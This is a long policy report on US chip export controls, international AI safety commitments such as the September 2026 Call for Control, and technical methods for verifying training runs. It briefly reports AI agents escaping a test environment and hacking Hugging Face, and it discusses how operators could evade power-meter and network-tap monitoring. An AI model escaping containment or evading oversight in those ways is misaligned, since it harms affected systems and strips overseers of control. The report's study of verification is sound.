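China also restricts purchases of foreign AI chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones. Bessent's remark that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy suggests that the policy applies more widely. The Chinese government is therefore largely blocking the sales that the H200 rule permits.

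Beijing has more leverage with rare earths, metals used in magnets, chipmaking equipment and many weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 its commerce ministry began to require export licences for seven of them. That October it announced a rule, much like the American foreign direct product rule, that would require a Chinese licence even for goods made abroad if they contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It planned to review sales for advanced chips case by case. In November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licence requirements. The episode showed that chip controls can bring retaliation, and that some of the harm might fall on American chip companies and their suppliers.

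### How much gets through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement was working. If one company had all 140,000 chips, it would have enough for a training run of Grok 4's size.

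Renting may be more important than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard. If this is right, the new rule threatens a large share of China's supply. Chinese companies seemed to think so, since they were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule appeared, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

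The best-known allegation of diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Critics have attacked the Commerce Department for not putting the company on the Entity List. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) presents the November rule partly as the department's attempt to show it was acting, after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

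Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The United States does not allow the export of these chips to China. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that anyone smuggled chips, since the companies could have rented them abroad. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, which could help distinguish smuggling from renting.

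Estimates of Chinese production are also uncertain, but they suggest it has been small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each one had matched an H100, the total would have been less than a seventh of the capacity now at Colossus 2. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has newer chips now. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. But Business Standard reports that other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

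### Do the controls preserve a lead?

The case for the controls is that Chinese developers lack chips more than any other resource. Qian's analysis supports this. Chinese companies also rent data centres in Malaysia, which they would hardly do if Huawei could supply enough good chips at home. On this view, the controls may never stop China from building frontier models, but they limit how many large training runs it can attempt and how many users it can serve.

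After four years of controls, Chinese models are nevertheless only about four to eight months behind, so critics can fairly ask what the controls have achieved. But nobody can observe how far behind China would be without them. The lag might be the same, or Chinese models might be level or ahead.

The main argument against the controls is that they speed up China's switch to domestic chips. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's, and the money and experience help Huawei improve. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. The company also lobbied against the remote-access rule, and it had a great deal of revenue at stake.

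But China planned to replace foreign chips with its own before the controls began. Its government announced in 2014 that it wanted a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, and its reluctance to buy H200s suggests that it would pursue that goal whatever Washington allowed. The controls have probably changed the behavior of Chinese companies more than that of the government. DeepSeek is now preparing to rewrite its software for slower Huawei chips, which it would have little commercial reason to do if it could count on Nvidia.

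The controls probably both limit China's access to advanced AI chips and encourage it to develop its own, so the case for them depends on timing. Anyone who expects the most dangerous or valuable AI systems within a few years should favour the controls, because Chinese chips do not yet seem close to filling the gap. The risk of creating a strong competitor to Nvidia matters more if the contest lasts decades. The H200 policy was an attempt to avoid this choice by selling China good chips but not the best ones. It has had little effect so far because China is not buying many.

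### Four bills in Congress

On 12 November 2026 the chairmen of three House committees asked for four bills on chip controls to go into the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

- The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over access to controlled chips through the cloud, and so remove much of the legal doubt about the November rule.
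- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, and sellers to report diversion.
- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and extend US controls over their companies if they did not.

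All four were still proposals in mid-November. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce them again. BIS can change its own rule much more easily, as it did when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it.

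## Which governments accept international verification?

No government is known to have agreed to let foreigners inspect its training runs. Governments have signed several declarations on AI safety since 2023, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But none of these agreements limits training runs, so inspectors would not yet have an international rule to check them against.

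Governments can still commit to a good deal short of inspection. This scale runs roughly from the easiest commitment to the hardest:

1. Dialogue: officials meet and exchange views, and need not reveal anything.
2. Incident notice: a government warns others when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does.
3. Shared testing methods: governments compare how they test models, without necessarily showing each other the models.
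4. Declarations: a government reports its large training runs or its computing capacity.
5. Outside evaluation: independent experts or a foreign agency test the model itself.
6. On-site inspection: foreign or international inspectors visit data centres and check what the chips did.

The order is debatable towards the top, since a government might find it easier to let foreign experts question one model over the internet than to hand over a list of all its data centres. But showing where a state's chips are, or whether it broke a limit on training, would take at least a declaration and some way to check it. Dialogue, incident notices and shared testing methods would not be enough.

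A company's consent to testing is also different from a government's. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The companies gave access voluntarily and could withdraw it, so their consent did not give Britain any right to test American models.

### What the AI summits and the UN have set up

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments, including the United States, China and India, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories promised to develop tools for safety testing but noted that national approaches might differ, according to Computer Weekly.

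Six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, but China did not. In the text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, they promised to cooperate on safety research and share best practices through networks of public institutes. The institutes formed an international network that November and have since tested models together, so their governments, most of them American allies, have reached the stage of shared testing methods.

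The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was less about safety. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign it. India hosted another summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

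In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the UN paper on verification. On 21 September 2026, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

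The panel has no power to demand documents from a developer or visit a data centre. UN Secretary-General António Guterres could only encourage people from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, as the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. The United States is unlikely to support stronger powers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

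### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre made the most ambitious request for verification on 21 September 2026, when they launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN. The signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and software.

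In the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
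- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Other leaders can still sign.

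None of the signatories agreed to inspection. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution, and a government could take part in those discussions and then decline to join. It could also join and still keep inspectors out of some sites. Israel, for example, belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency but has never opened all its nuclear facilities to the agency's inspectors.

The phrase "enable verification" is also vague. The signatories do not specify who would do the checking, or whether the institution would check states' compliance with a treaty or companies' claims about their models. An office that certified national testing institutes could fairly claim to enable verification without sending an inspector abroad.

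Another problem is that the signatories based the thresholds on capability rather than compute, and only tests can reveal capability. The institution could therefore convene states at the right moment only if the companies had already accepted the outside evaluation called for in the first demand.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing regime. The signatories did not explicitly ask for a slowdown. Few of them host a large training run, so most have given up little by supporting verification.

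### The Paris call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, which resulted in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed it. All but France had already signed the September Call.

Ten AI companies signed the Paris text, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. Evaluators' findings would go into a public directory unless they were sensitive, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews'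 *International security of the AI* (2026).

The signatories therefore endorse outside evaluation, and some of them build the models that evaluators would most want to test. But "some" testing could reveal very little if each company decides what to show. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), but the US government did not sign.

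### What the United States and China have put in writing

The written commitments between Washington and Beijing are short. Each government published its own account at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments wrote that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due no later than November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They had already held one dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint statement.

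The two accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese government continued to use "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference is trivial, but it is a good reason to be careful when one government reports what both have agreed.

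Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. For example, the published terms don't make clear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing, or how soon, if an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers. On 12 November the governments were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). There is no public sign that it works yet.

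### What American and Chinese leaders have only said

In prepared remarks on 10 November, before a trip to China, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a step toward shared testing methods, although each side could describe its tests without revealing any results.

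Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump had called for cooperation. The ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

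Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" but later mentioned only "major" military operations, which would exclude much of what armies do.

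In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. The later Shenzhen understanding would cover many more weapons, but it has no public text that either side could hold the other to.

Even with a written agreement, an outsider could hardly check whether a person had approved a particular strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if governments did not define which decisions humans must make.

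Trump's own position is unclear. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If so, neither government wants a slowdown. Xi, however, spoke publicly at the White House about managing AI for good and keeping it under human control, and in July he called for shared international rules and technical standards. China might therefore support more international rules without wanting slower development.

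In Shenzhen, Trump told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he also told Fox News that both men wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

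These statements are compatible if Trump would accept a bargain with Xi but not the authority of an international body. But it is unclear what the guardrails are. The Epoch Times, which first ran Frudd's report, asked the White House about the agreement and received no response before publication.

### The G20 summit in Miami

The United States holds the 2026 presidency of the G20. A White House official said in September that Washington would press the other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). The Call's signatories, which include G20 members Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye, had asked UN members to explore such a body.

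G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to HuffPost's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*, so the summit has not yet produced anything on AI. The American priorities are less regulation, affordable energy, and innovation in AI and other new technologies, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026), and do not include verification. Trump and Xi are also expected to meet there for the fourth time in 2026, but AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle a tariff truce and cuts to import duties.

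### Britain, Japan, India and Russia

Britain started the AI summits and has one of the most experienced government testing institutes, but it signed neither the September Call at its launch nor the Paris Call. It had also refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit because, a government spokesperson said, the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. That objection is less convincing for the September Call, which is about security risks and proposes an institution to deal with them.

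Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in Macron's meeting in November. He offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he wanted to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. That may be hard. A list of likely British priorities, which HuffPost attributes to an official familiar with the plans, includes public debt, financial reform, private investment and development banks, but not AI.

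Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also attended without signing. She supported more exchanges between countries on how to assess risks, but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Japan therefore seems comfortable with shared testing methods but reluctant to accept a common system of oversight.

India signed the declarations at Bletchley Park and at the 2025 Paris summit, but not the Call at its launch. *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, a commentary in NDTV Profit, predicts that India will side with Washington on growth and technology in Miami while pressing for the interests of developing countries.

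Russia has committed to the least. It did not sign the Bletchley declaration or the Paris Call, or the September Call at its launch. President Vladimir Putin has said that Russian AI developers can compete successfully abroad, according to АиФ's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек*. When he met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the three leaders pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement, EconoTimes reports.

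The table separates what governments have signed or published jointly from what their leaders have said or reported on their own. The names in the middle column come from the scale of commitment. An entry there means a government supports the measure, whether or not it has carried it out.

| Government | Supports in a signed or joint commitment | Has only said or reported on its own |
|---|---|---|
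| United States | Dialogue and incident notice with China; shared testing methods with allies | Exchange of testing practices with China; human involvement in major military actions |
| China | Dialogue and incident notice with the United States | Shared international rules; human control of AI |
| Signatories of the September Call | Incident notice; common standards; outside evaluation of companies' models; exploring an institution | Individual leaders' reasons for signing |
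| France | Incident notice; outside evaluation of companies' models | Macron's call for companies to be accountable |
| Britain and Japan | Shared testing methods | More cooperation on standards (Britain) and risk assessment (Japan) |
| India | General declarations on AI safety and inclusive AI | No clear position on verification |
| Russia | None of the commitments described here | Confidence in its own developers |

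No government in the table has promised to declare its training runs or computing capacity to another state, or to admit foreign inspectors.

### The EU's power to test models

The EU AI Act comes closest to compulsory international verification. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so European officials can evaluate an American or Chinese developer's model even if the developer's own government has accepted no verification.

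A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will, so the notice may arrive before the run is finished. The company must also keep technical documentation of the compute, time and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw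 it from the market.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should concentrate on powers of this kind. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued in September that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the US government could already hold developers liable under existing law.

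Spielkamp is probably right that enforcing the law would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. But the EU's power differs from verification between states in several ways:

- It binds companies, as a condition of selling in Europe. A developer that does not want an evaluation can keep its model off the European market, as a government could with a model it built for its own use.
- It does not cover AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is what rival governments would most want to check.
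- It works in one direction. American and Chinese officials gain no right to test European models in return, and the Commission must keep companies' trade secrets confidential.
- It is mainly a check on models. Article 92 does not provide for visits to data centres, and the Commission has no count of the world's chips to compare with companies' declarations.

The Commission could therefore establish a good deal about a model that a company had declared and put on sale, but it could not rule out that the company or its government had another training run under way.

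## How could one state check another's training runs?

Inspectors would have to find a country's AI chips before they could check what the chips do. Another state can look for them without that country's consent, for example by satellite. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the arms-control term national technical means for such methods, which make up five of the ten it covers. Three others need the country to admit inspectors, and two need rules on how companies build chips.

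A satellite can find a large building full of chips. But Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that outsiders can't reliably tell what the chips are computing. Checking a training run therefore requires the cooperation of the state that hosts it.

### Finding the chips

Factory records are the natural place to start, because few companies make AI chips. Each chip would get an entry in a registry when it left the factory, and its owner would report every sale or move. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find such a registry in seven. They think governments could already track new chips this way, and could halt production as a last resort.

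Inspectors could check a state's declarations against customs and bank records. If a region suddenly imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres needed, they would have reason to ask questions. Wasil and colleagues point to a precedent in the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks foreign buyers of American military equipment before and after delivery.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are Chinese-owned, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, still ten times as many as in the example of a 146-day training run. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal which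 building it is in. The data centres Epoch AI had located held only 15 percent of the chips.

Satellite images work well for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote software to detect data centres in satellite images. In his test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

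Electricity records have a similar limit. AI data centres use a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have counted.

Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the size of training run that an agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in about three days and the higher one in eight years. A site that satellites might just miss is therefore a serious problem only if the agreement sets a low limit. The detection estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried could hide even 100,000 chips, though with difficulty.

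Scher and Thiergart set three goals for verification, and the first is to know where the chips are. They describe two ways to confirm a declared location:

- Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure that none of them leave. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, this could begin almost immediately. It shows the inspectors the site and everything in plain view there.
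- The chip answers messages from servers in several cities, and the servers time the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. This reveals only a rough location, and nobody has to visit.

The second method is not yet secure enough to use against a state. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and current chips do not protect that key well enough. Anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

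### Checking what the chips do

Scher and Thiergart's second goal is to show that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden run. A data centre would keep a log of its work, and inspectors would need a way to test it. Baker and colleagues propose three kinds of equipment for this: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters.

Some AI chips already have security features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner. Developers could extend these features so that future chips keep a protected log of the code and models they run. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

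Both sides would have to trust the chip, which is difficult because someone could tamper with it during design, manufacture or packaging, and nobody could repair it afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey of ways to check chips for hidden flaws, which concluded that no single technique is enough against a capable adversary.

Taps avoid some of this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres. In the *Fingerprinting* design, a device on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change and does not reveal the data. The inspector receives only the hashes. A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else gets out. The inspector can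 later pick some hashes and demand the matching data, which the operator delivers to a secure facility for checking.

The weakest part of this design is the model's output. The same question can produce slightly different answers on different runs, and an operator could hide data in the differences. By the paper's worst-case estimate, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a very large data centre this way in under three days. The proposed remedy is software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable. DeepSeek published such software in 2026, and it reportedly causes little loss of speed.

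Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work.

### What a power meter can show

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable seems like a simple way to measure computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide from such a meter. They define β as the most hidden computation that the reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at peak speed in the same period. If β is 0.1, the operator could have hidden up to a tenth of the machine's peak capacity.

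The energy cost of an operation depends on the format of the numbers, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An honest operator might therefore have used more or less energy for the declared work, and a dishonest one can spend the difference:

most hidden operations = (uncertainty in energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy of the cheapest hidden operation

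Overhead is the power the machine uses for anything except computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so β is the smaller of the two limits.

Measurements on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, gave a β of 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to more than a whole machine's worth. β can exceed 1 because chips handle some number formats faster than the declared one. The worst case combines several conditions that may never occur together, but in a trial the researchers hid 0.41 of a machine's work.

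The bound falls to 0.34 if inspectors also re-run the declared work on their own hardware. This requires them to observe the chip's clock speed, and no method for doing so is ready. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead, the bound falls to 0.059.

Even an error of 5.9 percent may be too large. Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and do not offer a formula for a whole data centre, but if the same error applied to Colossus 2, 5.9 percent of a year's peak capacity would be about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or more than five training runs of Grok 4's size. Their tests also relied on the chip's own energy counter, and a separate meter would add its own errors. Power readings can support other evidence, but they are not enough to verify an agreement on their own.

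### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical without looking at any code. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a finished model send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

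Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. The group then sends out about one megabyte of text a second. In the simplest form of distributed training, a group would have to send an update as large as the model after every step. For a one-terabyte model, each update would take about 11 days over a link just fast enough for the text, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

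Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site, but they would learn almost nothing about the operator's models. The main risk is that developers are learning to train with less communication, so the limit might have to become stricter over time.

MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of powerful AI, favours going further by using chips that can only do inference. Some companies already sell chips that specialise in inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might be able to train on them. Manufacturers would have to design the chips to prevent training.

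### Re-running a sample of the work

Repeating part of a declared run is the most direct way to test whether it happened as declared. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out a method for checking the work of scientists who train models. Two states could adapt it as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it records the model's parameters at the start and end, the training data used, and the settings needed to resume training from that point.
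2. The developer commits to these records by hashing them all into a single code and publishing the code. The records stay with the developer, but any later change to them would no longer match the code.
3. The inspectors draw segments at random. They must do this after the commitment, so that the developer cannot know in advance which segments need to be genuine. If neither side trusts the other to draw, each can lock in a secret number, reveal it, and combine the two to choose the segments.
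4. The developer hands the records of the chosen segments to a trusted facility, which confirms that they match the published code.
5. The facility's computers load the starting parameters, repeat the training steps on the same data, and compare the result with the recorded end.
6. The inspectors learn whether the segments matched. The weights, code and data stay inside.

*OVIG* (2026) also requires each segment to start where the previous one ended, so that the developer cannot leave a gap between the declared starting model and the finished one.

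The comparison has to allow for small differences. Chips round their results, and different hardware may round differently, so even an honest re-run rarely produces exactly the same parameters. *SciCheck* measures the difference against how far the parameters moved during the segment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for customers of AI companies. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the records, and numbers that agree within a tolerance show that the computation was correct.

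A larger mismatch shows that the recorded steps did not produce the recorded parameters. Fraud, a faulty chip or a software bug could explain this, and the mismatch does not show what the chips did instead. Inspectors would presumably ask for an explanation and draw more segments.

A match shows only that the declared steps lead to the declared result. The chips might also have done other work, so inspectors would still need sensors or taps. A developer might also submit code or data designed to fool the check, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this as an unsolved problem.

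### How many segments are enough?

If a share p of the segments is false and inspectors draw k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose 5 percent of the segments are false and inspectors draw 60 at random. Each segment drawn has a 0.95 probability of being genuine, and the probability that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment.

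| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching one with 60 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2.7% | 81% | 110 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The second row is roughly the share of a year's work at Colossus 2 that a run of Grok 4's size would take. If the operator had logged such a run as ordinary work, inspectors would need about 110 draws for a 95 percent chance of noticing. The number of draws depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the total number of segments, so at the same share, a very large data centre does not need many more draws than a small one.

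The formula assumes that the samples are independent, meaning that each is drawn at random and doesn't affect the others. If inspectors saved effort by re-running six stretches of ten neighbouring segments, and the false segments were also clustered, they would effectively have only six samples. Their chance of finding a false segment would fall from 95 to about 26 percent. The formula also assumes that a re-run exposes every false segment it reaches. If it exposed only four in five, the chance would fall from 95 to 91 percent.

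Checking shorter segments takes much less computing time. A trusted facility with 1,000 H100s would need about 250 days to repeat 60 one-hour segments of a run on 100,000 H100s. It would need about four days to repeat 60 one-minute segments, with the same chance of catching a false one.

But short segments also create more records. Saving a copy of a one-terabyte model every minute produces about 1.4 petabytes a day. To limit storage, *SciCheck* proposes selecting segments at regular intervals and letting the developer delete the rest.

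The hardest part may be the facility. Both sides would have to trust its results and believe that the other side could not use it to steal a model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Harack and colleagues suggest building it in a neutral place, with both sides checking the hardware and software.

### Asking the people

Many people usually know about a large training run, and some might disclose it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These methods need no new technology, so governments could begin soon after reaching an agreement.

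American financial regulation shows that rewarding whistleblowers can work. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, according to Wasil and colleagues. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

Whistleblowing would be much riskier for an engineer in an authoritarian state, and the state might stop staff from contacting inspectors at all. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors speak to everyone, the authorities cannot identify an informer just by seeing who met them. An agreement could also limit what staff may report and keep the reports private, to prevent a whistleblower programme from being used to collect trade secrets.

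Interviews might reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection could help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

Resident inspectors, who work at a data centre permanently, would strengthen many of the technical checks. They could look for new cables, watch for chips leaving the building and notice when a meter had stopped working. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors would begin with continuous physical access and might need less of it as monitoring equipment improved. But resident inspectors would also learn a great deal about a site's layout, staff and routines.

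All of this would become less effective if AI systems did much of the work of building AI, because fewer people would know what was going on. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. In 2024, they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. MIRI adds that today's models still often break the rules their developers give them.

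### Testing the right model

Scher and Thiergart's third goal is to make sure that tests of a model are genuine. Each side also has to protect its secrets. The developer does not want to reveal the weights, and the inspectors may not want to reveal the test questions.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code, could help with both problems. The developer would supply the weights and the inspectors would supply the test, and neither could read what the other had supplied. Inspectors would also compare a hash of the weights with one taken during training or from the model in use. They would learn the test results and whether the hashes matched.

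Simple versions should be available soon, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a state. MIRI also notes that in 2026 AI models' capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three using equipment and three using people. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify an agreement on its own, so using several provides backup. The table shows what exists and what inspectors would learn.

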